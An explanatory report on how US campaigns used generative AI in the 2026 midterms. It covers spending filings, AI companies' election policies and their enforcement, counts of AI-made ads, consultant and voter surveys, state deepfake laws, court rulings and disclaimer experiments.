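By early September 2026, 39 candidates for Congress had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. The Washington Post found these payments in federal campaign finance filings, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) reproduces much of the Post's article. About 30 parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) had also reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700.

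These numbers look small beside the AAPC survey, in which 74 percent of respondents named ChatGPT among their tools. About 470 seats in Congress were up for election, so even with only two candidates for each seat, 39 would be about 4 percent of the candidates. The Republican National Committee's $9,700 would pay for $20-a-month subscriptions for about 20 people for two years.

### Why filings miss most AI use

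Many AI subscriptions cost too little to appear in campaign spending records. Federal law requires a campaign to name a payee only once its payments to them exceed $200 in an election cycle, and a $20-a-month subscription doesn't pass that threshold until the eleventh month. The Dallas Express cites one filing just above the threshold, in which the committee of Melissa Chaudhry, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Washington state, reported spending $220.70 on ChatGPT.

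Other payments are hard to recognise. Campaigns describe their expenses in a few words, such as "software" or "digital services". A payment to Google could be for advertising, email or Gemini, and a payment to Microsoft could include Copilot along with Word and Excel. The Post's totals also cover only OpenAI, so they would exclude a payment like the $2,614 that the Texas Defense PAC, a pro-gambling group, reported making to Anthropic, according to the Dallas Express.

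The biggest gap in the spending records comes from consulting firms that buy AI tools themselves, which 82 percent of AAPC's respondents said their firms did. A consultant could use one subscription to write for ten candidates, and none of the candidates' filings would show a payment for AI.

Most congressional campaigns report their spending quarterly, so an analysis published in early September covers little spending after June, when the general election campaign was still getting started.

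The filings therefore give a minimum number of paying campaigns but cannot be used to estimate the actual number. They also contain little about how campaigns used the tools. Two candidates reported using their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising, in effect reporting that they had broken the company's rules. A third reported using AI to draft and personalise political messages or create synthetic media, but did not name the product.

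### What the AI companies allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, summarise research and polls, analyse data, write code, brainstorm slogans and help with a speech or script that a person will deliver. They may not use it to create campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts or personalised ads, to decide which voters should receive which message, or to run a chatbot for the public. Messages tailored to particular groups break the rules even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

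OpenAI's rules permit most of the uses that AAPC's respondents valued, namely drafting client materials, summarising, brainstorming, automating internal work and coding. They prohibit writing copy for emails, texts or fundraising appeals, which 20 percent named. Ad scripts are harder to classify, because an actor may read a script aloud in an ad that millions of people see. The survey didn't ask which product people used for which task, so it can't show how many consultants break the rules.

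OpenAI says its ban is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Two weeks before the midterms, it updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to confirm that the ban covers images and video. The company also continued to refuse political advertising on ChatGPT.

The word "scaled" has caused confusion for years. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write an early version of the rules. Malfacini had told The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was only trying to stop "scaled use". The user pointed out that another OpenAI policy seemed to forbid campaign content altogether. The current rules still don't specify how many messages count as scaled use.

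For the 2024 election, Anthropic (2024) banned the use of Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations. Users complained that this also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, so Anthropic replaced the blanket ban with narrower ones on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. Examples of banned uses in its April 2026 election rules include deceptive political campaigns and fake content meant to influence political debate. An honest fundraising email to a candidate's whole mailing list therefore seems acceptable with Claude but not with ChatGPT. A version aimed at mothers would probably break both companies' rules.

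Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) sets general limits for its AI products. An automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists impersonating real people and spreading false claims about elections among the banned uses. Both bans are limits on deception, so Google's approach is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's.

Google has separate rules for the advertising space it sells. According to its *Political content* page, in some regions it accepts election ads only from advertisers whose identity it has verified, and it restricts how they can target people. A week after the midterms, *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the company had clarified its ban on using AI to impersonate public figures, which applies even when the ad discloses the AI. The ban doesn't affect television, and because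 it is part of a policy on unacceptable business practices, it isn't clear how Google will apply it to political attack ads.

### Uneven enforcement

The Post tested OpenAI's rules by asking ChatGPT for campaign material. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers, which the rules prohibit. About a month later, it refused the same request. It also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, but refused later the same day.

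The Mozilla Foundation had earlier used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy at the time explicitly banned them. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI set up a "war room" in late October 2026, after the Post's tests, to watch for violations of its terms during the midterms.

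Consistent enforcement would be difficult because ChatGPT has no record of where its text will end up. A consultant who wants a warm paragraph about childcare doesn't have to mention a campaign, so people who are open about their purpose are the most likely to be refused.

Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary. A campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education, for instance, but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. The distinction has some logic, since OpenAI is worried about mass persuasion and a policy paper persuades few people until someone publicises it. But Wilson's complaint is stronger for small campaigns. One post for a town council candidate is hardly "scaled" in the ordinary sense, yet OpenAI lists campaign posts among its prohibited uses.

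The rules also give campaigns a reason not to disclose their AI use. A campaign that writes "ChatGPT, advertising" in a public filing is admitting to something that could get its account closed. This probably makes filings, and perhaps interviews, less complete.

### Counting AI-made advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising, has published the main series of counts of AI-made ads. Its researchers find these ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and using reports from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising. Their coders also flag ads that appear to contain AI visuals, and the team then confirms each one. The count covers broadcast television, streaming television and online ads.

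For each ad, the project uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on it. The totals therefore mostly reflect the price of airtime and online placement, and very little of the money went to AI companies. An ad made in an afternoon can add a million dollars to the total if a campaign shows it often enough. Videos that candidates post on social media without paying to promote them don't add to the totals.

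The first three rows of this table come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and, for October, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The last row comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

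| Date of count, 2026 | AI-made ads | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October (ads through October 11) | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% (see below) | not given | not given |

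The remaining ads came from independents and from groups advertising on issues. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

Deck credits the post-election total to Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a journalism institute, and doesn't name the organisation that did the counting. That organisation was probably Wesleyan, because Deck says the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits Wesleyan's figure of just under $50,000.

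If so, the 90 percent is probably the Republican share of spending, although Deck calls it a share of ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Republicans already accounted for 88 percent of spending in October. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent, the researchers would have had to find about 200 more ads, all Republican, in the last few weeks. They had added only 56 between the September and October counts.

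Some of the growth during 2026 comes from better detection. Wesleyan published its first count in May, when its coders had just started looking for AI, so some of the ads added by September may have aired in the spring. But the spring increase was also real. Twenty of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April.

Improved detection may also explain part of the fall in the share of ads with disclaimers. A search for disclaimers finds labelled ads easily, but a reporter or coder has to notice the unlabelled ones. As the coders caught up, they would have found more unlabelled ads. The number of ads with a disclaimer still rose, from about 16 in May to about 59 in October. Because unlabelled ads are harder to find, the true share of AI-made ads that carry a disclaimer is probably below 27 percent.

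### A small share of political advertising

By May, the project had found $19.7 million in spending on AI-made ads, about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and gubernatorial races.

There is no matching total for October, but other figures give an upper limit on the share spent on AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project put spending for the cycle at $2.23 billion by the middle of June. Senate advertisers spent nearly $500 million between September 8 and 27 and another $463 million in the two weeks to October 11, according to releases from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). These figures add up to about $3.2 billion, which excludes all advertising in July and August and the autumn ads for House and governors' races. The $137 million spent on AI-made ads was therefore at most about 4 percent of the total, and probably a good deal less.

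$187 million is less than 6 percent of the same $3.2 billion, which advertisers had spent by October 11. They increased their spending in most of the top Senate states in late October, so the share for the whole election must have been even lower.

These percentages cover only the AI use that Wesleyan could detect. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said it catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. As an example of an obvious deepfake, he cited an ad in the Maine governor's race that shows a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. According to Rogelberg, campaigns also use AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Viewers would have little reason to suspect that such a shot was AI-generated.

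### Why few AI-made ads fit with high weekly use

Most of what consultants do with AI never appears on screen, so a small share of AI-made ads is compatible with the finding that 83 percent of them use AI every week. If a consultant uses Claude to summarise polls, Gemini to improve a script and ChatGPT to draft a client proposal, then films the ad with a real candidate and crew, Wesleyan would count no AI-made ads. The same could be true of ads made from Trent Wisecup's scripts, which he uses Gemini to grade and Claude to review.

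Only 16 percent of AAPC's respondents listed creative content among the most valuable uses of AI, and many do work that never involves making ads, such as polling, fundraising or data analysis.

The ad counts therefore can't confirm the 83 percent either. A few firms making cartoonish attack ads could have produced 220 ads even if most consultants had never used a chatbot. Greenwood presents the survey and Wesleyan's count as two signs of the same rapid adoption, which is a reasonable description of the trend. The counts do show that AI-made ads went from almost nothing in 2024 to a visible part of the 2026 campaign. The AAPC surveys could easily have missed this change because they asked so little about visual tools.

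### The party split

Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the AI-made ads in the October count, and Democratic sponsors for 12 percent. This gap is much wider than the 15-point Republican lead in daily AI use that AAPC found among consultants.

Republicans accounted for 88 percent of spending on AI-made ads, and their larger advertising budgets explain only a little of that lead. In the two weeks before October 11, Republican candidates benefited from $267 million of Senate advertising and Democrats from $196 million, so the Republican share was about 58 percent.

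Wesleyan's method of finding ads probably makes the partisan split look wider than it is. Republican advertisers have used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). One ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI-made version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. Coders can spot ads like these immediately and reporters write about them, but both could easily miss a Democratic ad with an AI-made street scene or narrator.

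But a difference in detection would account for the whole gap only if Wesleyan were nearly seven times as likely to catch a Republican AI ad as a Democratic one, because the October percentages imply about 178 Republican AI ads and 26 Democratic ones. With a smaller difference, such as catching 60 percent of Republican AI ads and 20 percent of Democratic ones, Republicans would have made about 70 percent of the two parties' AI ads, instead of the 87 percent in the count.

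Disclaimers could distort the split between the parties in either direction. If Democratic advertisers label their AI ads more often, a search for disclaimers will find a larger share of Democratic AI ads than Republican ones. State laws could also affect the split, because AI ads are easier to find where the law requires a label, and the two parties don't advertise equally in every state.

Other evidence points to a real difference in how willing each party is to use AI in public. In Anchor Change's small survey in May, Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to report generating images, video or audio. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos and hoped that voters' unease about them would hurt Republicans. Still, Wesleyan's count of Democratic AI ads rose from about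 six in May to about 26 in October.

Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan project's directors, thinks Republican voters are more likely to accept AI ads because leaders such as President Trump have supported building AI infrastructure. That link is uncertain, since Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63 percent of Republicans opposed building a data centre in their area, and a voter could welcome data centres but still dislike fake videos.

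Katie Harbath told the Post that candidates usually hand "more risky stuff" to outside groups, and consultants expected them to do the same with AI ads as the election approached. Wesleyan's count would list such an ad under the outside group's name, and the candidate's own filings would not show it.

Democrats lead in recorded AI spending by congressional offices. The Next Web reports that Democratic offices in the House spent $54,165 on identifiable AI tools, compared with $15,782 for Republican ones, and that ChatGPT appeared in the records of 44 Democratic offices and 27 Republican ones. This public money is for official work and may not be spent on campaigns. The records also leave out free accounts and the Copilot licences that the House buys centrally. Still, the figures are further evidence that the Republican lead in AI-made ads doesn't extend to every kind of AI use in politics.

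## What consultants and voters find acceptable

Weekly use of AI rose by 24 percentage points between the two AAPC surveys, but consultants' views on ethics and regulation barely changed. The share who wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns went from 65 percent in 2025 to 67 percent in 2026.

### What consultants consider ethical

AAPC described several hypothetical uses of AI and asked whether each was ethical, unethical or dependent on the context. Four appear in the 2026 results. The first is making a small edit to an ad, such as adding an American flag to the background. The second is using software trained on past campaign data to find out which digital ads best persuade voters or raise money. The third is creating realistic audio of a candidate reading an unrecorded quote they gave to a newspaper or magazine. The fourth is making an ad that presents invented voters, with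 AI-generated faces and words, as "typical supporters". AAPC asked about the last two both with and without disclosure.

| Use of AI | Ethical, 2025 | Ethical, 2026 | Unethical, 2025 | Unethical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and improving digital ads | 85% | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| Small edits to an ad | 77% | 80% | 7% | 7% |
| Audio of a candidate's printed quote, disclosed | 42% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
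| Audio of a candidate's printed quote, not disclosed | 10% | 14% | 84% | 76% |
| Invented supporters, disclosed | 21% | 21% | 73% | 69% |
| Invented supporters, not disclosed | 3% | 5% | 96% | 91% |

The first two rows swap two figures that appear to be mislabelled in the 2026 deck, where AAPC's summary table gives 87 percent for small edits and 80 percent for ad testing. On the next slide, 84 percent of daily AI users and 74 percent of other respondents called small edits ethical, and no average of those two numbers can reach 87. Weighting them by group size gives 80 percent, and the same calculation for ad testing gives 87. The summary table also reverses the 2025 figures, which are 85 percent for ad testing and 77 percent for small edits in both the 2025 deck and the AAPC Foundation's summary.

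Disclosure made the most difference to the audio, which 48 percent of consultants accepted with a disclosure and 14 percent without one. Most still rejected invented supporters even when the ad disclosed them. One possible reason is that the candidate really said the words in the audio, so a disclosure corrects the only false impression, but disclosing an invented supporter doesn't make the support real.

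In the 2025 survey, 58 percent of respondents approved of an ad made entirely with AI if the campaign disclosed it, compared with 14 percent if it didn't. Only 20 percent approved of disclosed edits that changed the context of a scene, such as removing protest signs or adding people to a crowd. But 69 percent thought it ethical to use AI to infer which voters had lost a job or were short of money and tailor emotional appeals to them. The same share approved of AI-drafted fundraising emails that imitate a candidate's personal voice. Consultants were therefore more comfortable with AI that helps choose or write a message than with AI that voters could mistake for a real recording.

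FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Republican consultants and 56 percent of Democratic consultants said ads made entirely with AI are ethical if the use of AI is disclosed. The article dates these figures to "this year", but they come from the 2025 survey.

AAPC writes that growing adoption hasn't changed views on what is ethical. That is broadly right, although opinion moved slightly towards acceptance in all six rows of the table. The largest change was an eight-point fall in the share who called undisclosed audio unethical, which is about as large a change as chance alone could plausibly produce in samples of this size.

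Some of the change may come from the growth in daily use. In 2026, 55 percent of daily users accepted the disclosed audio, compared with 38 percent of everyone else. If both groups had held the same views a year earlier, the rise in daily use alone would account for about four points of the six-point increase in overall approval.

Republicans and Democrats differed less on these judgments than on regulation. Forty-eight percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats accepted the disclosed audio, and large majorities of both rejected the use of invented supporters without disclosure.

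### Worries and regulation

When consultants ranked their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, 63 percent included deepfakes that mislead voters and 61 percent included the spread of misinformation. The next most common concern, included by 28 percent, was campaigns overhyping or misusing AI they don't understand. All three figures were within two points of the 2025 results.

One consultant interviewed in 2025 worried that well-meaning supporters might make an AI version of the opponent and end up damaging the campaign. Another respondent, a Democrat who judged the 2026 Pollie Awards, saw entries that used AI to create false videos of opposing candidates. AAPC had made deepfake ads ineligible for its awards three years earlier, so some entrants either didn't know the rule or thought it didn't apply to them.

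Sixty-seven percent of respondents wanted more regulation, with 25 percent wanting much stricter rules and 42 percent wanting some additional ones. Eighty-two percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation, though sampling error means the true Republican figure could be a little under half. In their written answers, respondents asked mostly for rules on deepfakes and disclosure. A Republican who wanted less regulation argued that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors."

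Consultants disagreed more about who should lead in setting standards. Forty-four percent chose federal or state governments and 49 percent chose some form of self-regulation: 33 percent named industry organisations such as the AAPC, 12 percent campaigns or consultants themselves, and 4 percent technology companies. Democrats preferred government by 59 to 40 percent, and Republicans preferred self-regulation by 57 to 31 percent. At least 23 percent of all respondents favoured more government rules but did not choose government to lead.

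The public has similar views on regulating AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers a survey that overlapped in time with AAPC's and drew 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. By June and July the total was 68 percent. The question wasn't about campaigns, so the close match with consultants' views may be partly a coincidence, but the results give no sign that consultants are unusually hostile to regulation.

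### What voters object to

In October 2026 the AAPC Foundation published a survey of 1,568 likely voters. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, gives the share who found each of these uses unacceptable:

| What the campaign uses AI for | Unacceptable if not disclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
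| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writing fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure lowered voters' objections by only two to five points. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told Greenwood that voters accept "back-office stuff" but worry more as AI becomes a tool of deception. The ranking of the three uses supports this, but about half of voters objected to AI-written fundraising messages, which are among the least deceptive things a campaign can send.

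Other polls suggest that voters still want disclosure. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 74 percent of 1,000 adults polled in May 2026 said campaigns should always have to disclose that AI had written, edited or generated their messages. Another 18 percent said only for certain kinds of content, and fewer than 4 percent said never. Anchor Change reports that in a poll of 1,010 likely voters that month by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 57 percent called disclosure of AI-generated content very important and another 21 percent called it somewhat important.

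These answers are consistent if voters see disclosure as a warning rather than permission. A person can want to know that a video is fake and still think the campaign shouldn't have made it.

Verasight also asked how people would react if they learned that a campaign had used AI to write websites, advertising and scripts for canvassers. Forty-five percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11 percent said more likely, and 44 percent said it would make no difference. These answers probably overstate the effect on votes, because the question did not specify a candidate, party or opponent, and voters who dislike AI may still prefer the candidate who used it to the opponent.

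In a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them this campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). The real number could be higher, because people can't report a fake they never noticed, or lower, because some may have mistaken a real ad for an AI one.

Academic research also finds that the public distinguishes between uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) identifies three categories from three studies with more than 7,600 American respondents: running the campaign, reaching voters, and deception. It reports that people generally dislike AI in campaigns. The tasks that consultants valued most fall under running the campaign.

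### Where consultants and voters disagree

Only two cases in the AAPC surveys are similar enough to cases in the voter survey to compare, and neither is an exact match. The questions also differed. Consultants judged whether a use was ethical and could answer that it depended on the context, while voters judged whether it was acceptable.

The AI voice allows a better comparison between consultants and voters. Without disclosure, 76 percent of consultants called the audio unethical and 84 percent of voters called it unacceptable. With disclosure, the consultants' figure fell to 40 percent, but the voters' figure fell only to 80 percent. Part of the disagreement about disclosed audio may come from the questions, because consultants were considering words that the candidate had really said, and the voters' question, as Greenwood describes it, didn't specify this.

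In the second case, fundraising, 69 percent of consultants in 2025 accepted AI-drafted emails that imitate a candidate's voice, while 51 percent of voters in 2026 objected to undisclosed AI-written fundraising messages. The practice put to consultants should have been harder to accept because it involved imitating a person, so the real gap may be larger.

Familiarity with AI could explain some of the difference. A quarter of the likely voters used AI daily, compared with 57 percent of the consultants, and consultants who used it daily were more permissive than those who didn't. Consultants also know that other people already write much of a candidate's ordinary campaign email. A voter who thinks the candidate writes it has more reason to be disappointed on learning that AI did.

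The surveys can't show whether consultants are more tolerant than voters of fake videos of opponents, because AAPC didn't ask about them. Greenwood also didn't report any question to voters about invented supporters.

### What state laws require

Thirty-one states had passed laws on AI-generated election content by July 2026, up from 26 when the AAPC Foundation, promoting its compliance guide, called them a "costly and confusing patchwork." The total of 31 comes from MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* and includes laws that courts have blocked. Other counts differ slightly. FiftyPlusOne cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of at least 29 in June, and Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026) counts Maryland's law, which took effect that month, as the 30th.

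Most of these laws allow AI-made depictions of candidates if the ad carries a disclaimer. In Delaware, the label reads "This audio/video/image has been altered or artificially generated." Some states specify the wording and type size. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and when it was used.

A few states ban deceptive deepfakes even when they are labeled. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) gives Maryland and Texas as examples, and MultiState adds Minnesota and Oregon. These bans are closer to the views voters gave the AAPC Foundation, since 93 percent rejected a fake video of an opponent even with a disclosure.

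The laws usually cover only realistic content that could convince a reasonable person that something happened when it didn't. They don't apply to a consultant who has ChatGPT summarise a poll, and they generally exempt satire and news reporting. Some apply only if the sponsor intended to deceive voters or harm a candidate, which is hard to prove. Others also cover distributors who should have known the content was fake.

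Many of the laws apply only shortly before an election, most often in the last 90 days. Texas's ban covers only the last 30 days. In June 2026, the pro-Trump group Citizens for Sanity announced a Texas ad in which an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico sings in a dress. The ban did not yet apply because the election was almost five months away, and the group could also have argued that the ad was parody.

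Enforcement also varies by state. In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

### Courts and the lack of a federal rule

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, and judges have blocked several of the state laws. A federal court halted most of a California law in 2024, ruling that it probably restricted too much legitimate expression, including satire. Courts also blocked a Hawaii law and a second California law that required social media platforms to remove deepfakes.

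In the most recent case, from Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state, and the committee sued. On September 16, 2026, a federal judge ruled that Montana's law was probably unconstitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The judge agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law restricted more speech than that purpose required.

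The judge also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative ads. That may explain the finding, since a campaign could use AI without a label to flatter its own candidate but not to attack an opponent.

The headline *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else while the case continues.

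No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, voted against writing a new rule on deepfakes. It instead issued guidance confirming that an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate or party applies to any technology. That ban may not cover a deepfake of an opponent in an ad that openly names its sponsor, because the sponsor isn't necessarily claiming to speak for the opponent's campaign.

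The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed in August 2024 that political ads on television and radio disclose AI-generated content. The proposal had not become a rule by the midterms, so a consultant who runs the same ad in several states may need a different version for each.

### How consultants have responded

Sixty-eight percent of consultants in the 2026 AAPC survey said they were very or somewhat familiar with state laws or proposals on disclosing AI in political ads, but only 15 percent were very familiar. AAPC asked everyone who was at least a little familiar with them whether the laws had affected their firm's approach. Of the full sample, 3 percent said their firm had changed its approach significantly, 12 percent said it had made some adjustments, and 44 percent said it had changed nothing but was monitoring developments.

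This small response doesn't necessarily mean that consultants ignored the law. Most of the uses they valued never appear in an ad, and 15 percent said the laws didn't affect their type of work. The survey also took place in March, before the 90-day windows for the November election opened.

In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, a September article for the Associated Press, Goldin (2026) reported that state laws hadn't stopped campaigns from running AI ads without disclosure. Many of these ads may have been legal, because some states have no disclosure law and others exempt some ads based on their content or the date they run.

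### The association's own position

The AAPC opposes both deepfakes and rules that would make campaigns label every use of AI. Its board unanimously adopted a ban on deepfakes in 2023. The ban covers highly realistic AI-made or altered likenesses meant to lead voters to false conclusions about a candidate, party or issue (AAPC, 2023). Members may not use deepfakes even with a disclaimer.

AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* sets out a more detailed standard based on three questions. The first is whether the content implies a factual claim, such as that someone said something or was in a certain place. If it doesn't, the campaign doesn't need to include a disclosure. If it does, the second question is whether the campaign has independent evidence for the claim. If so, the campaign should cite the evidence, and disclosure is optional. If not, the third question is whether the content itself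 serves as the proof. A campaign should never distribute fabricated proof, even with a label, and should add a label if it isn't sure.

AAPC does not require a label on AI-made pictures of a generic neighbourhood in an ad about housing costs, but it says a staged scene of a particular factory closing should carry the word "Dramatization". It forbids fake audio of an opponent. AAPC considers the label "AI-generated content" useless because it doesn't tell viewers which parts are real. It also tells members to follow state law wherever the law is stricter.

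In one respect this standard is more permissive than the members' own views. The second question makes disclosure optional when a campaign recreates a public statement that it can document. The survey's audio of the printed quote fits that description, but 76 percent of consultants called it unethical without a disclosure. The framework is also somewhat inconsistent, because one of its examples, a recreation of a documented town hall meeting, does call for a label. Another example allows an AI copy of a candidate's voice to read the candidate's own approved script in a radio ad without disclosure. Most voters told the AAPC's research arm that they found AI copies of a candidate's voice unacceptable.

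The association has a commercial interest in this position, because its members sell persuasion and it believes that disclaimers make ads less persuasive. AAPC's *October 17, 2024 Advocacy News* (2024) warned that proposed disclaimers on AI-generated texts and calls "could turn off voters before they hear your message" and might add costs for small campaigns. The AAPC Foundation later ran an experiment in which an AI disclaimer increased mistrust even of an ad made without AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that Sweet presented the result as a warning to the people writing disclosure laws.

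### The argument over broad disclaimers

In its letter to the FCC, AAPC (2024) gave the example of two campaigns that retouch a candidate's hair colour, one with AI and one by hand. Only the campaign that used AI would need a disclaimer. A deceptive attack ad made with ordinary editing software would not need one either. This is a strong objection to the FCC's definition, which covered almost any computer-generated depiction of a person or event. It is weaker against the many state laws that cover only realistic depictions of things that never happened.

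AAPC also objected to the loss of airtime. It estimated that an AI disclaimer takes about four seconds, so the disclaimer and the existing statement that the candidate approved the ad would together use nearly eight seconds of a 30-second spot. A written label in the corner of the screen would take much less away from the ad, though viewers might overlook it.

The effect of disclaimers on trust is harder to judge. They are meant to make viewers suspicious of deceptive ads, but they mislead viewers if they cast the same suspicion on a truthful ad that used AI only for a background image. A broad disclaimer rule does both, and which result is more common depends on how many labelled ads are deceptive.

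Groups with no stake in the consulting business share some of these concerns. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *AI Ad Disclosures (H 7543)* (2026) opposed a bill to label all AI-generated media posted on public platforms, arguing that it raised serious First Amendment problems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supported the aim of the FCC's proposal but feared the rules would be ineffective without further provisions. Katie Harbath, who wants campaigns to disclose much more, compares the label "AI was used" to announcing that "computers were involved". She proposes that campaigns publish a policy on how they use AI and give more specific notices as the AI comes closer to dealing with voters directly.

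Supporters of disclosure laws stress speed. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Tracker* of state legislation that a deepfake could appear hours before an election, too late for anyone to debunk it. A label on the video reaches viewers at once. A broad rule also has a practical advantage over AAPC's three questions because it doesn't rely on campaigns to decide whether their own ads are deceptive, a question they have an obvious reason to answer in their own favour.

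Enforcing a broad rule still requires someone to establish that an ad contains AI-generated content. At a 2025 hearing of California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's disclosure law for political ads, experts concluded that no detection method was perfect and that enforcement would need human investigators as well as software. AAPC's standard also doesn't bind a campaign that makes a deepfake in-house or hires a firm that isn't a member.

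## Experiments on AI-made ads and messages

Most consultants in AAPC's 2026 survey rated AI as effective in their own work, but nobody measured whether their ads or emails had improved. An experiment can measure this, because random assignment means that any difference between groups comes from either the message or chance.

Most experiments on AI in campaigns test whether people react badly when they learn that a campaign used AI, or whether AI can change their minds. Researchers have paid much less attention to drafting client proposals and summarising research, the uses that consultants value most.

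### Disclaimers on political ads

For its disclaimer experiment, the AAPC Foundation made an ad in which a fictional candidate for mayor promoted himself and contrasted himself with his opponent. It produced two versions from the same script, one with no AI content and one that used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different people watched each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

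According to Campaigns & Elections, approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the notice appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Viewers also began to watch more closely and critically. A notice in larger type reduced trust, but many viewers missed it in smaller type. People familiar with the technology were less likely to report losing trust.

The Foundation presented the results at the Pollies conference in March 2026, but neither the magazine nor the session description, AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), gives the number of viewers or the size of the drop. The magazine also doesn't report how the two versions compared when neither carried a notice, which would show whether the AI footage itself hurt the candidate.

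A dip when the notice appears doesn't necessarily mean that viewers think less of the candidate when the ad ends. Any text that suddenly covers part of the screen might distract them, so a fair test would include a neutral notice of the same size. The wording could also affect the result. The Foundation chose this notice as the most generic one that state laws require, but "manipulated" implies that somebody has tampered with the ad, even when the ad is ordinary.

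*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) also tested wrong labels, measuring people's brain activity in a laboratory as they looked at correctly or incorrectly labelled faces. The labels affected signals linked to categorising and evaluating a face, but not a later signal linked to emotion. This suggests that people treat an AI label as information, so a false label could mislead them. However, looking at a face in a laboratory is very different from watching a campaign ad.

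New York University's Center on Technology Policy published an experiment with about 1,000 participants in 2024, before the Foundation's similar one, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Campaign Trend Podcast nevertheless calls the Foundation's experiment the first empirical research on how AI disclosures in political ads affect trust.

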